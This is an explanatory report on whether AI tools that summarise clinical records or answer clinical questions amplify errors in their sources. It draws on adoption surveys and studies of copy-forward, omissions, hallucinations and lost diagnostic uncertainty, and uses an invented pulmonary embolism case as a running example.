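# Whether AI tools that summarise or relay clinical information amplify errors from their sources

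## What these tools do and what it means to amplify an error

Hospitals and clinics use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to condense medical records, draft notes and letters, write replies to patients and answer clinicians' questions. These tools work from sources such as charts, consultations, patients' messages and journal articles. Some of this material is wrong. A diagnosis may be out of date, a medication list may lack a drug, or a paper may report a result that later trials contradict. A tool can repeat such an error, leave it out or point it out. It can also amplify the error, which means stating it with more certainty or detail than the source did, making it more prominent or spreading it to more places.

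A language model produces text by predicting which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next, adding it, and repeating. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of writing. To summarise a chart, software puts the chart's text and an instruction into the model's context window, the stretch of text the model can process at one time, and the model continues from there. The continuation is often accurate, but nothing in the prediction process checks the text against the patient's actual condition. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, distinguish this generative AI, which creates new text, from predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an outcome such as a fall or a readmission.

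### Four uses

A chart summary condenses notes, test results and letters that may span years. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built and opened to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and other advanced practice staff in September 2025. The user opens a tab inside the patient's record, chooses which types of document to include and from what dates, and types a question. The system gathers the documents, places them in the context window and returns an answer, usually in under 20 seconds. If the record is too long for the window, the system splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. Summaries were the most common request, at about 30% of queries.

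Drafted notes and letters come mainly from ambient scribes, software that drafts the clinical note from the speech in a consultation for the clinician to review. A patient's mistaken memory of an old diagnosis can therefore enter the record as easily as a correct one. Other tools in this group write discharge summaries from the chart.

Some tools draft replies to messages that patients send through a portal (the clinic's website or app). The model works from the patient's message and, in some systems, parts of the chart. A clinician then edits and sends the reply.

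A different sort of product takes clinical questions, searches the medical literature and writes an answer from what it finds. OpenEvidence is the best known in the United States. An error it relays may come from a flawed paper or from a false assumption in the question.

### How many hospitals and clinicians use them

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimate that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, based on a national survey answered by 2,203 hospitals. They describe this as more than double the 2024 rate, which somewhat overstates the growth because the 2024 figure covers only tools integrated with the electronic record. The share of hospitals using integrated tools rose from 31.5% in 2024, as Everson and colleagues found, to 61% in 2025.

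Individual doctors lag behind their institutions in using AI tools. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, 72% used at least one AI tool. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were only aware of AI tools in their practice.

| Use | US hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | US physicians, early 2026 (American Medical Association) |
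|---|---|---|
| Chart summaries | 33% for nursing handoffs; 26% for transitions of care | 28% |
| Notes and letters | 73% for ambient scribes; 34% for patients' discharge summaries | 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes; 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes |
| Replies to patients | 42% | 19% |
| Clinical questions | 54% for decision support, including predictive AI | 39% for summaries of research and standards of care |

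A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its clinicians use the tool, which probably explains much of the gap between the columns. Customer data from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic records, gives some support to the figure that hospitals reported for scribes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) uses this data and reports adoption at 62.6% of Epic's hospitals in June 2025, including some that were still installing the software.

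OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of a study in *JAMA*. Just over half the queries concerned clinical decisions. The company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. It is sensible to look up topics outside one's specialty, but the person asking is then often not well placed to notice a wrong answer.

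British family doctors use these tools less. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* draws on a 2025 survey of 2,108 practising GPs. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 57% of AI users who named their tasks used it for documentation and note-taking. Among GPs under 35, 15% used tools they had brought to work themselves.

### One outdated line in a chart

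In an invented example, a man of 61 arrives at an emergency department in March with chest pain and shortness of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, writes "possible pulmonary embolism" in the note and orders a CT scan. That evening the radiologist reports no clot. The doctor treats a chest infection instead and sends the man home, but nobody corrects the note. In October the man sees a surgeon about a knee replacement, and the surgeon asks the software for a summary of his chart.

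The note fairly described the doctor's thinking when she wrote it, but it was out of date by evening. That makes it a *source error*, which is a false, outdated or missing statement in the material the tool receives. The error matters in October because a surgeon who thinks the man has had a clot before may prescribe more blood thinner than he needs, raising his risk of bleeding.

If the summary lists "possible pulmonary embolism" under active problems, the tool has relayed the error at its original strength. This is an *inherited error*, a source error that reappears in the output.

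Or suppose the list contains only the worn knee. The error is gone, and the surgeon is no worse off, but it is hard to give the tool much credit without knowing why the line disappeared. A model that shortens charts by removing old, tentative diagnoses would produce the same list for a man whose embolism was real. In his case the missing line would be an *omission*, meaning clinically relevant information in the source that the output leaves out. Smith and Judeh (2026), of the company Accuity and the Icahn School of Medicine, describe a composite case of this sort in an opinion article, *A prebill control plane for record integrity*. A young woman's scan confirms an embolism after a long flight. Her chart is then reduced to the diagnosis and the start of treatment, losing the flight and her contraceptive pill, which help to explain the clot.

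The most useful output would set the two documents side by side: "Emergency note of 3 March lists possible pulmonary embolism; CT report of the same day shows none." The model can write this only if it has both documents. In ChatEHR the user picks the document types, and only a third of the sessions that Shah and colleagues logged drew on all of them. If a surgeon loads the notes but not the diagnostic reports, the model does not receive the correction. Splitting a long record into chunks might cause a similar problem, since the note and the CT report could end up in different chunks. Shah and colleagues do not report such a case, but the design seems to allow it.

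### Faithful and wrong

*Faithfulness* is agreement between the output and its source, whether or not the source is true. *Factual correctness* is agreement between the output and the patient's actual condition or, for a general medical question, the best available evidence. People often call both "accuracy", but the embolism example shows why it is a mistake to conflate them.

If the surgeon loaded only the notes, and the summary makes ten separate claims that the notes all support, its faithfulness is ten out of ten. One of those claims is the possible embolism, which the scan ruled out seven months ago, so the summary's factual correctness is nine out of ten. Even a careful comparison of the summary with the notes would not reveal this error. If the model had instead written "no history of pulmonary embolism", factual correctness would have risen to ten, but faithfulness would have fallen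 to nine because the notes don't support that claim.

Summaries are usually scored on how faithful they are to their source. Shah and colleagues used software to break each ChatEHR summary into single claims and look for support in the patient's record. They called a claim a hallucination if the retrieved text did not support it and an inaccuracy if the text contradicted it, and they found an average of 2.33 such claims per summary. This is a reasonable way to look for *added errors*, false statements in the output that the source does not contain, although an unsupported claim may happen to be true. But the method assumes that the record is correct, so an outdated diagnosis that the model copies accurately would count as a success. If the record held both the emergency note and the scan report, how the claim "possible pulmonary embolism" was scored would presumably depend on which of them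 the software retrieved.

### Forms of amplification

If the summary's list of problems then opens with "known pulmonary embolism", one changed word has turned a suspicion that lasted an afternoon into a fact about the man. Smith and Judeh class this as unsupported addition, their term for text whose diagnostic certainty or factual claims go beyond the clinical evidence. They also note that qualifiers, including words that mark uncertainty or timing, tend to disappear when text is shortened. The model may therefore replace "possible" with a stronger word or drop it to save space, and in both cases the summary presents the embolism to the surgeon as fact.

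A tool can also add false detail to an error. "Pulmonary embolism in March, treated with apixaban for three months" repeats an error from the source and adds another, since nobody prescribed the man apixaban, a blood thinner. The invented treatment makes the diagnosis more believable, because a named drug and a duration look as if somebody checked them, and treatment usually implies that a doctor confirmed the disease.

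A summary can also amplify an error more subtly, by making it more prominent without adding anything false. In March the line sat in the middle of one emergency note among dozens of documents. If the summary puts "possible pulmonary embolism" at the top of the page, a surgeon who would never have opened that note now sees it first. Bringing buried items forward is much of what clinicians want from these tools. One of ChatEHR's pilot users described a lymph node biopsy that pathologists could not diagnose after almost 70 stains. The tool found a diagnosis from another institution, which led them to the answer. That diagnosis was right, but the tool might have brought up a wrong one just as readily.

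Finally, the surgeon's office copies the error when it uses the summary to draft letters to the family doctor, the anaesthetist and the patient. Each letter mentions the possible embolism in exactly the words of the original note. The error is now in four documents besides the note, counting the summary, and anyone who wants to correct it has to find them all. The next clinician to open the chart may also take the agreement between these documents as confirmation, although they all repeat the same line from March.

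Some of these forms are easier than others to detect by checking the summary against the source. The word "known" and the apixaban depart from the note, so comparing the summary with the note can reveal them. Moving the error or adding a third copy of it changes no claim, so a tool could get a perfect score for faithfulness and still have amplified the error.

### The same work without the tool

Clinicians have long practised copy-forward, the reuse of text from an earlier note in a new one. Smith and Judeh write that copying and templates were spreading errors before generative AI. They expect AI to make errors spread faster and more widely, and to make that spread harder to see, though this is their judgement rather than a measured result.

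The fair comparison is with a busy clinician who reads or copies the same source unaided. Records that people write by hand also contain plenty of errors. A perfectly careful reader who opened every document would catch the March error, but few surgeons have time to do that. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* cites an estimate of nearly two hours of documentation for every hour of direct clinical time. Without the software, the surgeon in October might skim the last few notes, see "possible pulmonary embolism", never open the scan report and carry the phrase into his own letter. He might instead miss the note, or ask the patient whether he has ever had a clot.

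A comparison between a tool and clinicians working without it has to include how errors change as well as how often they are repeated. In a hypothetical set of a hundred charts, each contains one outdated diagnosis. Hurried surgeons working alone repeat 70 of these diagnoses, and the tool repeats 60. The tool has the lower *propagation rate*, the share of source errors that reappear in the output, so it is an improvement by that measure. But 20 of the tool's 60 errors have changed from "possible" to "known", compared with only two of the surgeons' 70, because the surgeons mostly pasted the original wording. Whether the tool has made patients safer depends on how much more harm a confident error does than a tentative one, which the propagation rate does not measure.

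Counting errors in the tool's output alone doesn't settle the question either. Shah and colleagues' figure of 2.33 unsupported claims is for machine summaries, and there is no matching figure for summaries that clinicians wrote from the same charts. Smith and Judeh cite one inpatient study that directly compared the two and found more errors in model-written discharge narratives than in those written by physicians. But that study compared only the drafts. In practice, a surgeon reads the machine's draft and can still open the scan report before acting on it, so the comparison that matters for the man with the knee is between the surgeon with the summary and the same surgeon without it.

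## Errors already in medical records

The chart of the man with the worn knee already contained an error seven months before any software summarised it. Most AI tools that summarise or relay clinical information work from charts like his.

Many people contribute to a patient's chart, which contains a note for each visit or day in hospital, lists of diagnoses, medications and allergies, test results, and letters from other clinics. These documents can contradict each other. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) counted the words in the records of nearly two million patients at Penn Medicine, a health system based in Philadelphia. The median record had 4,285 words, but some were so long that the mean was 16,826, more than half the length of *Hamlet*. Doctors presumably most want summaries for the patients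 with the longest records.

### What patients find in their own notes

Patients can notice errors that nobody else would, since they know which operations they have had and which drugs they take. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients of three US health systems that let people read their doctors' notes online. They invited 136,815 patients in 2017, and 29,656 responded. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note and answered the questions about errors, 21.1% had found something they thought was a mistake, not counting typos. Of those, 42.3% called the worst mistake serious, including 480 people who called it very serious.

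The researchers could classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes, some of them under more than one heading. These are the main types:

| Type of mistake | Share of the 356 | One patient's example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 27.5% | An early, non-invasive breast cancer became "disseminated cancer"; another doctor sent condolences |
| Medical history | 23.9% | A pianist came about pain in the hand; the note recorded no hand pain |
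| Medications or allergies | 14.0% | An infusion dose was wrong by a factor of ten |
| Tests and results | 8.4% | A summary gave two cancerous lymph nodes; the full report gave three |
| Physical examination | 6.7% | The note recorded examinations that nobody had done |
| Wrong patient | 6.5% | A plan to change medication relied on somebody else's blood results |
| Wrong side of the body | 3.4% | The note named the wrong eye for an operation |

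The lymph node case most closely resembles what can go wrong with an AI summary, although it involved an ordinary pathology report. The patient said the doctor had read only the report's summary. After the patient pointed out the third node, the doctor changed the treatment plan.

The 21.1% is the share of patients who reported a mistake, not an estimate of how many charts contain errors. Nobody checked the patients' claims against the records, fewer than a quarter of those invited responded, and patients can only report errors they notice. Among patients who had read four or more notes, 27% reported a mistake, compared with 9.9% of those who had read one.

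Healthwatch's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) has a similar figure for England, where 23% of 1,800 adults had noticed errors or gaps in their records. Gaps were more common than false statements. Of the people who had noticed a problem, 29% said a diagnosed condition was missing, and 9% had found one they did not have. Some of the gaps may not be real, because the NHS app shows patients only a summary of their family doctor's record, usually going back no further than November 2023. A tool with access to only part of the record would also lack information that the full record contains.

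### How the errors get in

Many errors are made when information is first written down. *Lost in transcription*, a 2025 study of surgical ward rounds, compared the team's discussion with the resulting notes. The notes omitted nearly a third of the major points, meaning those whose omission would directly or seriously affect care. For 11% of patients, the notes contained at least one incorrect plan. Later readers can correct these errors only if the correct version is in another document.

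Other entries are true at first and then go out of date. Drugs stay on the medication list, and diagnoses on the problem list, until somebody removes them. Patients in Bell and colleagues' survey found drugs they had stopped taking still listed as active. One patient, by then in recovery from addiction, kept finding a history that described current drug use.

Information also goes missing between organisations. England has no single record that covers every service, and people told Healthwatch that parts of their history disappeared when they changed family doctor. The information usually still exists in another service's records. Some of the US patients also reported that medications vanished from their records when their clinic switched to a new record system.

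Records can also contain text that belongs in another patient's chart. Clinicians who spoke to Corby, Ash and colleagues for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025) named this as one of the risks of copying and pasting, and Healthwatch heard from people whose records held details of a relative with the same name. A mix-up that gets the patient's sex wrong is easy to spot, but another patient's blood results can look plausible.

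Billing codes can also record a suspected diagnosis as an established one. RACmonitor's trade-press article *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* quotes the US coding guideline for hospital inpatients, under which coders record a diagnosis that is still "possible" or "suspected" at discharge as though it were established. Outpatient services do not follow this rule, so it would not have affected the man with the chest infection, who went home from the emergency department. If the hospital had admitted him and then discharged him with the same uncorrected line, his billing codes would show a pulmonary embolism without the word "possible". A tool that read those codes would pick up a definite diagnosis that no doctor had made.

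### How copy-forward keeps them there

US hospitals generally expect a new note for every visit and every day of an inpatient stay. Most of a patient's information stays the same from one day to the next, so clinicians paste in passages from earlier notes or, in some systems, duplicate a whole note and edit it. Corby and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and students. One called these copying tools "a survival mechanism", and all 22 acknowledged that copying can make notes less accurate.

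Errors stay in a note when people don't finish editing it. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) spent about 100 hours watching surgical teams at a US teaching hospital. One resident (a doctor in specialist training) wrote in the plan that a patient's feeding tube was out, but text copied from the previous day still described it as in place elsewhere in the note. The resident found it tedious to check and edit this every time. A senior surgeon told the researchers about a note that recorded skin staples in a wound. The surgeon knew this was wrong but had no time to correct it and did not tell the note's author.

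To measure how much text clinicians reuse, Steinkamp and colleagues analysed all of the about 104 million notes on Penn Medicine's adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They counted words as duplicated if they were part of any ten-word run that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Of roughly 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates. The share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in those written in 2020.

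Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the collection begins in January 2015 and the first notes had almost no earlier text to match. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) compared each note only with the patient's previous one, which makes its trend less vulnerable to this problem. It still found that the median share of repeated text rose by 10.9 percentage points between 2009 and 2018, across nearly three million notes.

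Duplicated text can be correct. A note that a surgeon removed a patient's appendix in 1998 remains true each time it is copied. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a sensible response to software that scatters information over hundreds of documents, and they warn that a simple ban would make important facts harder to find. Their paper argues for replacing separate notes with shared, editable documents, and two of its three authors have affiliations with companies. Steinkamp and colleagues also warn of "viral copies of errata", errors copied so many times that nobody can correct them all. This is plausible, but they did not check whether any of the duplicated text was false.

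### Errors in copied text in one intensive care unit

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, studied 60,127 daily progress notes written between 2017 and 2022 in the medical intensive care unit at Oregon Health & Science University. The record software logs where each character comes from, so they could separate copied text from text that a template filled in and text that the doctor typed or dictated. In residents' notes, the copied share rose from 42% to 56% over the period, while the share that residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

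One reviewer then examined the copied text in a random sample of 180 notes that residents wrote in 2022, leaving out seven because the patient had left the unit that day. The reviewer masked the rest of each note and compared the copied passages with primary evidence such as orders, radiology reports and the log of drugs nurses gave. Copied text counted as an error if it did not match evidence from the 24 hours before the note's final revision.

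The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the 173 notes, or 86%, which comes to about three per note. They fell into three groups:

- *Omission* (320 errors, 61%): something happened but the text left it out. One patient had an order for the antibiotic ampicillin every four hours, and the plan did not mention it.
- *Commission* (143 errors, 28%): the text contradicted what happened. One note had the sedating drug quetiapine on hold while the patient was still receiving it.
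- *Temporal error* (58 errors, 11%): the text described a situation that had since changed. One note recorded a better oxygen reading and a plan to stop dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. The reading had since fallen, and the team had restarted the drug.

Most of the errors (450) were in the assessment and plan, the part of a note that a later reader is most likely to want.

These numbers cannot show whether copying makes notes less accurate overall, because the reviewer checked only copied text and there is no error rate for typed text to compare it with. A resident typing the note from scratch might also have forgotten the ampicillin. Only temporal errors rose with the share of copied text, whereas we would expect errors of every kind to rise if copying were the main cause. The link was also weak, with a correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Temporal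 errors also became slightly more common the longer a patient had been in hospital. Both results fit the idea that copying mainly causes errors because it leaves outdated text in notes.

The count of omissions is probably the least reliable. Because the reviewer masked the typed and templated text, a drug that the resident had added by hand could in principle have counted as missing, and the paper does not explain how the review handled this. The other two groups are also hard to separate. The phrase "No new imaging", copied from a note two days old, counted as commission because the patient had since had two scans or X-rays. It may well have been true when first written, so outdated text could account for more than 11% of the errors.

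The study also covers a single unit, where a patient's condition can change by the hour, and no second reviewer checked the first's judgements. Grattan and colleagues note that they may have wrongly counted some errors where a doctor placed an order just after signing the note. But they could not verify what patients said about their symptoms, so they will have missed other errors. They did not assess whether any of the errors mattered to the patient.

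A summary tool that read only the notes could repeat any of the 201 contradicted or outdated statements, and it could not supply the 320 missing items. If it also received the orders and the drug log, it would have much of the evidence that the reviewer used to find the errors.

### When one error looks like many confirmations

The feeding tube error is fairly easy to catch because the note contradicts itself. An error is harder to see when the contrary evidence is in a different document. *Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) discusses a 77-year-old woman whose admission note included a plan for heparin to prevent blood clots. Nobody ordered it. The next team copied the plan, and it appeared for four consecutive days in notes signed by more senior doctors. Two days after going home, she returned with a pulmonary embolism. Heparin might not have prevented it, but anyone who read only the notes would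 have had good reason to think she had received the drug.

Errors are hardest to spot when they are plausible, often repeated and not contradicted elsewhere in the chart. Hirschtick (2012), in *Sloppy and Paste*, describes a real case like the invented one of the knee patient. A 78-year-old man went to an emergency department with chest pain, and his history listed "PE", a common abbreviation for pulmonary embolism. The doctor ordered a CT scan to look for another clot, but when the doctor went to explain this, the patient said he had never had one. The doctor searched the record and found that "PE" had first appeared nearly a decade earlier, where it clearly stood for "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted it under past medical history by mistake. Others then copied it for years, and it reached the problem list.

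Each copy made the diagnosis look better supported, though none added evidence. Suppose a doctor who asks a patient about past illnesses wrongly records a clot one time in 20. If three doctors each ask independently, all three will make this mistake about once in 8,000 patients, so three matching notes would be strong evidence. If the second and third doctors copy the first, the chance that all three notes are wrong is still one in 20, but the notes look the same as if each doctor had asked.

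Notes signed by different clinicians often repeat the same observation. In Steinkamp and colleagues' data, 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a note by another author, although shared templates may explain some of that. Grattan and colleagues found that in 18 of their 173 notes, the entire physical examination was another author's text. When a doctor rewords a copied line, its origin is even harder to detect, because software that looks for identical passages will miss it. Rewording by a language model has the same effect, and AI tools now write some of the notes.

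Repetition also makes errors harder to correct. The emergency doctor added a statement that the man had never had a pulmonary embolism, but Hirschtick points out that the record contained many entries confirming the diagnosis and only one refuting it. The next doctor could easily copy an older note and spread the error again. *Safe practices for copy and paste in the EHR* (Tsou et al., 2017) recommended that record software make copied text easy to identify and show its *provenance*, meaning where it came from, who or what wrote it, and when. Without that information, anyone who wants to know whether ten mentions of a clot come from ten observations or from one has to trace them back through years of notes, as the emergency doctor did.

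## How a summary keeps, changes or loses what the record says

To summarise the knee patient's chart, a tool has to select documents, fit them into the model's context window, pick out what matters, deal with contradictions and write readable prose. Ordinary software usually does the selecting and fitting, and the language model does the rest all at once as it generates text. At any of these steps, the tool can drop the scan that ruled out the embolism while keeping the line that suggested it.

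### Selecting the notes

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tried a summary tool that Epic built into its record software. The tool worked from hospital discharge summaries and from emergency and outpatient physicians' notes. These sources did not include radiology reports, so the tool would have missed the knee patient's scan result, which nobody had added to a note.

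A summary can also miss a correction that arrives after it is written. The medical reference service epocrates describes a ten-week pilot by Grolleau and colleagues at a Stanford hospital, in which software emailed draft summaries of hospital stays to the attending physicians overnight. Some of the information missing from the drafts concerned later events, and some was in laboratory and pathology data outside the notes. For example, a biopsy result that comes back in the morning can overturn the diagnosis in a draft, even if that diagnosis was the best available when the draft was written.

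Some tools use only a small part of the chart. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated an Epic summary tool across Mount Sinai's seven hospitals and released the results in August 2026 as a preprint, not yet peer reviewed. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool used a mean of 5.8% of the available notes. "Cherry-picking", Yesil Science's term for this, seems too harsh because about half the text in Penn Medicine's records was duplicated and many old notes have no bearing on the current visit.

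A tool that uses only a small share of the notes is more likely to include an error that clinicians have copied many times than a correction that appears once. Suppose a chart has 50 notes, of which ten repeat a false diagnosis and one corrects it. A tool that takes three notes at random has about a 50% chance of including the false diagnosis and a 6% chance of including the correction. Real tools don't pick at random. One that favours recent notes would include a recent correction but miss an old one that clinicians had ignored in later notes.

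### Fitting the notes into the model's input

The San Diego tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words), including the summary itself. That is very roughly 6,000 words, while the mean record at Penn Medicine had almost 17,000. Physicians mentioned the limit in 27 of their comments, and one complained that it had restricted a summary to two notes.

The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Kahl and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1 accepts 400,000 tokens, so few charts would exceed a recent model's limit. They also warn that longer inputs cost more and sometimes make the output less clear.

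Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, show that a model can fail to answer most questions correctly when a record exceeds its input limit. They tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 breast cancer patients. Llama-Poro-2-70B, a model adapted to Finnish, answered 92.6% of questions correctly for the shortest quarter of records but only 6.2% for the longest quarter, where records exceeded its limit. Llama-3.1-70B, which could take in the whole record, fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%. The quarters contained different patients and questions, which may account for some of the difference but seem unlikely to explain a fall to 6.2%.

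Anyone testing a question-answering tool would notice a failure on that scale. When a tool summarises a truncated chart, the failure may be harder to notice, because the summary can still be fluent and accurate about the notes that fit.

Another way to summarise a long record is to extract facts from it first and then write the summary from those facts. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tried something similar with transcripts of mock primary care consultations. When GPT-4 listed the facts before writing each note, instead of writing it straight from the transcript, major hallucinations across 25 notes rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. A major error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

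These were short conversations rather than long charts, and a better extraction prompt might have done less damage. But the result fits a concern about summarising in stages. If the list of facts leaves out "possible" before "pulmonary embolism", the model that writes the final summary from that list cannot restore the word.

### Choosing what matters

Even if a model can take in the whole chart, its summary has to leave most of it out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) measured how selective clinicians are by comparing the notes from 5,000 admissions to a large US academic hospital with the clinician's own narrative of each stay in the discharge summary. GPT-5-mini judged whether each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes appeared in the narrative, and labelled 5.9% as directly included and 30.5% as indirectly related. The notes averaged about 580 sentences per admission, of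 which about 34 were directly included. These shares are approximate, because GPT-5-mini's labels agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians who labelled a sample of the sentences.

A summary may well drop an error, but it can probably lose a correction more easily, because a correction is often a negative finding. "Pulmonary embolism" is a serious diagnosis that bears on any operation, while "no embolism on CT" is one of hundreds of negative findings in a chart. When Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to include "ALL important negations", major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, although they also changed the prompt in several other ways at the same time.

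Repetition may also affect what a summary includes. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict which sentences a clinician would include, and it could take into account how often the same sentence recurred in other notes. A summariser that treated repetition as a sign of importance would favour an error that clinicians had copied for years over a correction that someone wrote once. One of the San Diego summaries listed the same adverse drug reaction twice, with a different source each time. That reaction was real, but a false one listed this way would have seemed independently confirmed.

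Newer models still leave out a good deal. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write narratives for 25 admissions and asked two clinicians to review possible omissions. The summaries had an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions each that at least one clinician confirmed. That figure covers only the ten possible omissions that OmitEHR ranked highest for each summary, so there may have been more. Requiring both clinicians to agree would have given a lower number.

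### Resolving contradictions

If the model receives both the emergency note and the scan report, its summary can include both accounts, include only one, or blend them. The scan report should take precedence because it is later and more conclusive, so the model has to determine both the order of events and the strength of the evidence.

GPT-4 sometimes confused an earlier plan or order with what was finally decided or done, even within a single note. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had the model summarise one emergency note for each of 100 patients. Two summaries gave an interim plan as the final one. One of them told the reader to follow up on laboratory tests and psychiatric recommendations, which was the plan when one doctor handed over to another, but the final plan was that the patient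 was safe for discharge. A third summary got the treatment wrong because a doctor had ordered acetaminophen (paracetamol) that the patient never received. Three cases in 100 summaries is not many, but a ten-year chart gives a model many more chances to make this mistake.

Questions about the order of events can be very hard for some models. In Saukkoriipi and colleagues' study, the models differed most on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, with accuracy ranging from 4.7% to 98.7%. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), a model labelled sentences that carried information about change over time. Of its 30 outright mistakes, 28 came from overlooking words that only imply time, such as "old". A summariser that overlooked the same word could present an old clot as a current one.

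The outcome can also vary between attempts. Researchers at Mount Sinai compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Yesil Science does not report what differed, and many of the differences may have been trivial. But if a surgeon requested the summary twice, one version might include the scan result and the other omit it.

The hardest charts for a summariser are probably those like the one Hirschtick described, in which many entries confirmed a pulmonary embolism and one refuted it. *EHRSummarizer* (2026) sets out a design for a summary tool and proposes tests on records with old diagnoses, discontinued drugs and several admissions, but it gives no error rates for such records.

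### Writing fluent text

Doctors write notes in fragments, with question marks, abbreviations and incomplete dates. Turning these notes into full sentences requires many small decisions about wording, and readers of the summary never see those decisions.

Words that mark doubt are easy to lose because a sentence is grammatical without them. TechTarget reports that the information missing from summaries in the Stanford pilot included diagnostic uncertainty and competing diagnoses. A researcher would normally count a missing "possible" as an omission, but its effect on the surgeon is the same as if the model had added a false diagnosis.

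One way to keep a summary from losing doubt about a diagnosis is to require a field for it. The template in one of Asgari and colleagues' better prompts required a status for every problem on the list: active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. A model that dropped the word "possible" would still have to choose one of these. The paper does not report how often GPT-4 chose the right status.

Summaries can make dates too precise as well as lose them. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes software that turns mental health notes into timelines. Human reviewers found 608 timing errors, with at least one in 50 of the 52 notes. In 175 of these errors, the software gave a more specific time than it should have, mostly for drugs that patients took before admission. An AI judge missed 169 of those 175, but it flagged 602 timing errors overall, so comparing only the totals would have made it look accurate.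 An invented date is a form of amplification, like the invented course of apixaban in the knee patient's summary.

Expanding an abbreviation can hide an error. The emergency doctor in Hirschtick's case could trace "PE" back through the record and see that it had first stood for "physical examination". If a tool replaces "PE" with "pulmonary embolism", somebody who reads only the summary no longer sees the ambiguous abbreviation and has no reason to suspect a mix-up. The same could happen with "MS", which can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. Neither Asgari and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues count wrong expansions separately, so it is unclear how common they are.

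A model can also misstate how severe a condition is. Kahl and colleagues report a summary that gave the wrong grade for a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. In their discussion, they say the tool wrote "severe" instead of "moderate", but the physician's comment they quote says the cardiology note graded the stenosis as severe and the summary called it moderate. An overstated grade might lead to unnecessary treatment, while an understated one might delay a valve replacement. According to the comment, the note also covered earlier heart scans. If one of those showed only moderate narrowing, the model may have picked up an outdated grade, though the paper does not establish this.

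Finally, a model may fill gaps in a record with guesses to produce a fluent summary. The notes that Williams and colleagues used had some passages blacked out to protect patients' identities. Of the 48 hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries, 15 filled in this missing text. The most dangerous was a diagnosis of "vertigo, likely due to a stroke" for a patient who had a migraine. These 15 errors are partly a product of the study, because working charts do not have redactions. But blank fields and unfinished sentences in working charts could lead a model to make the same kind of guess.

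### Measured rates of added errors and omissions

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to compare prompts. Two doctors checked every sentence of the resulting notes against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations. The reviewers also checked the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts and found that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%).

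They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions, and the paper concludes that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for most of the major errors (286, compared with 84 hallucinations).

The 1.47% pools results from good and bad prompts, and apparently from 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, so it is not the error rate of any one product. The two best prompts produced one and two major hallucinations across 25 notes. When they wrote the paper, all its authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes.

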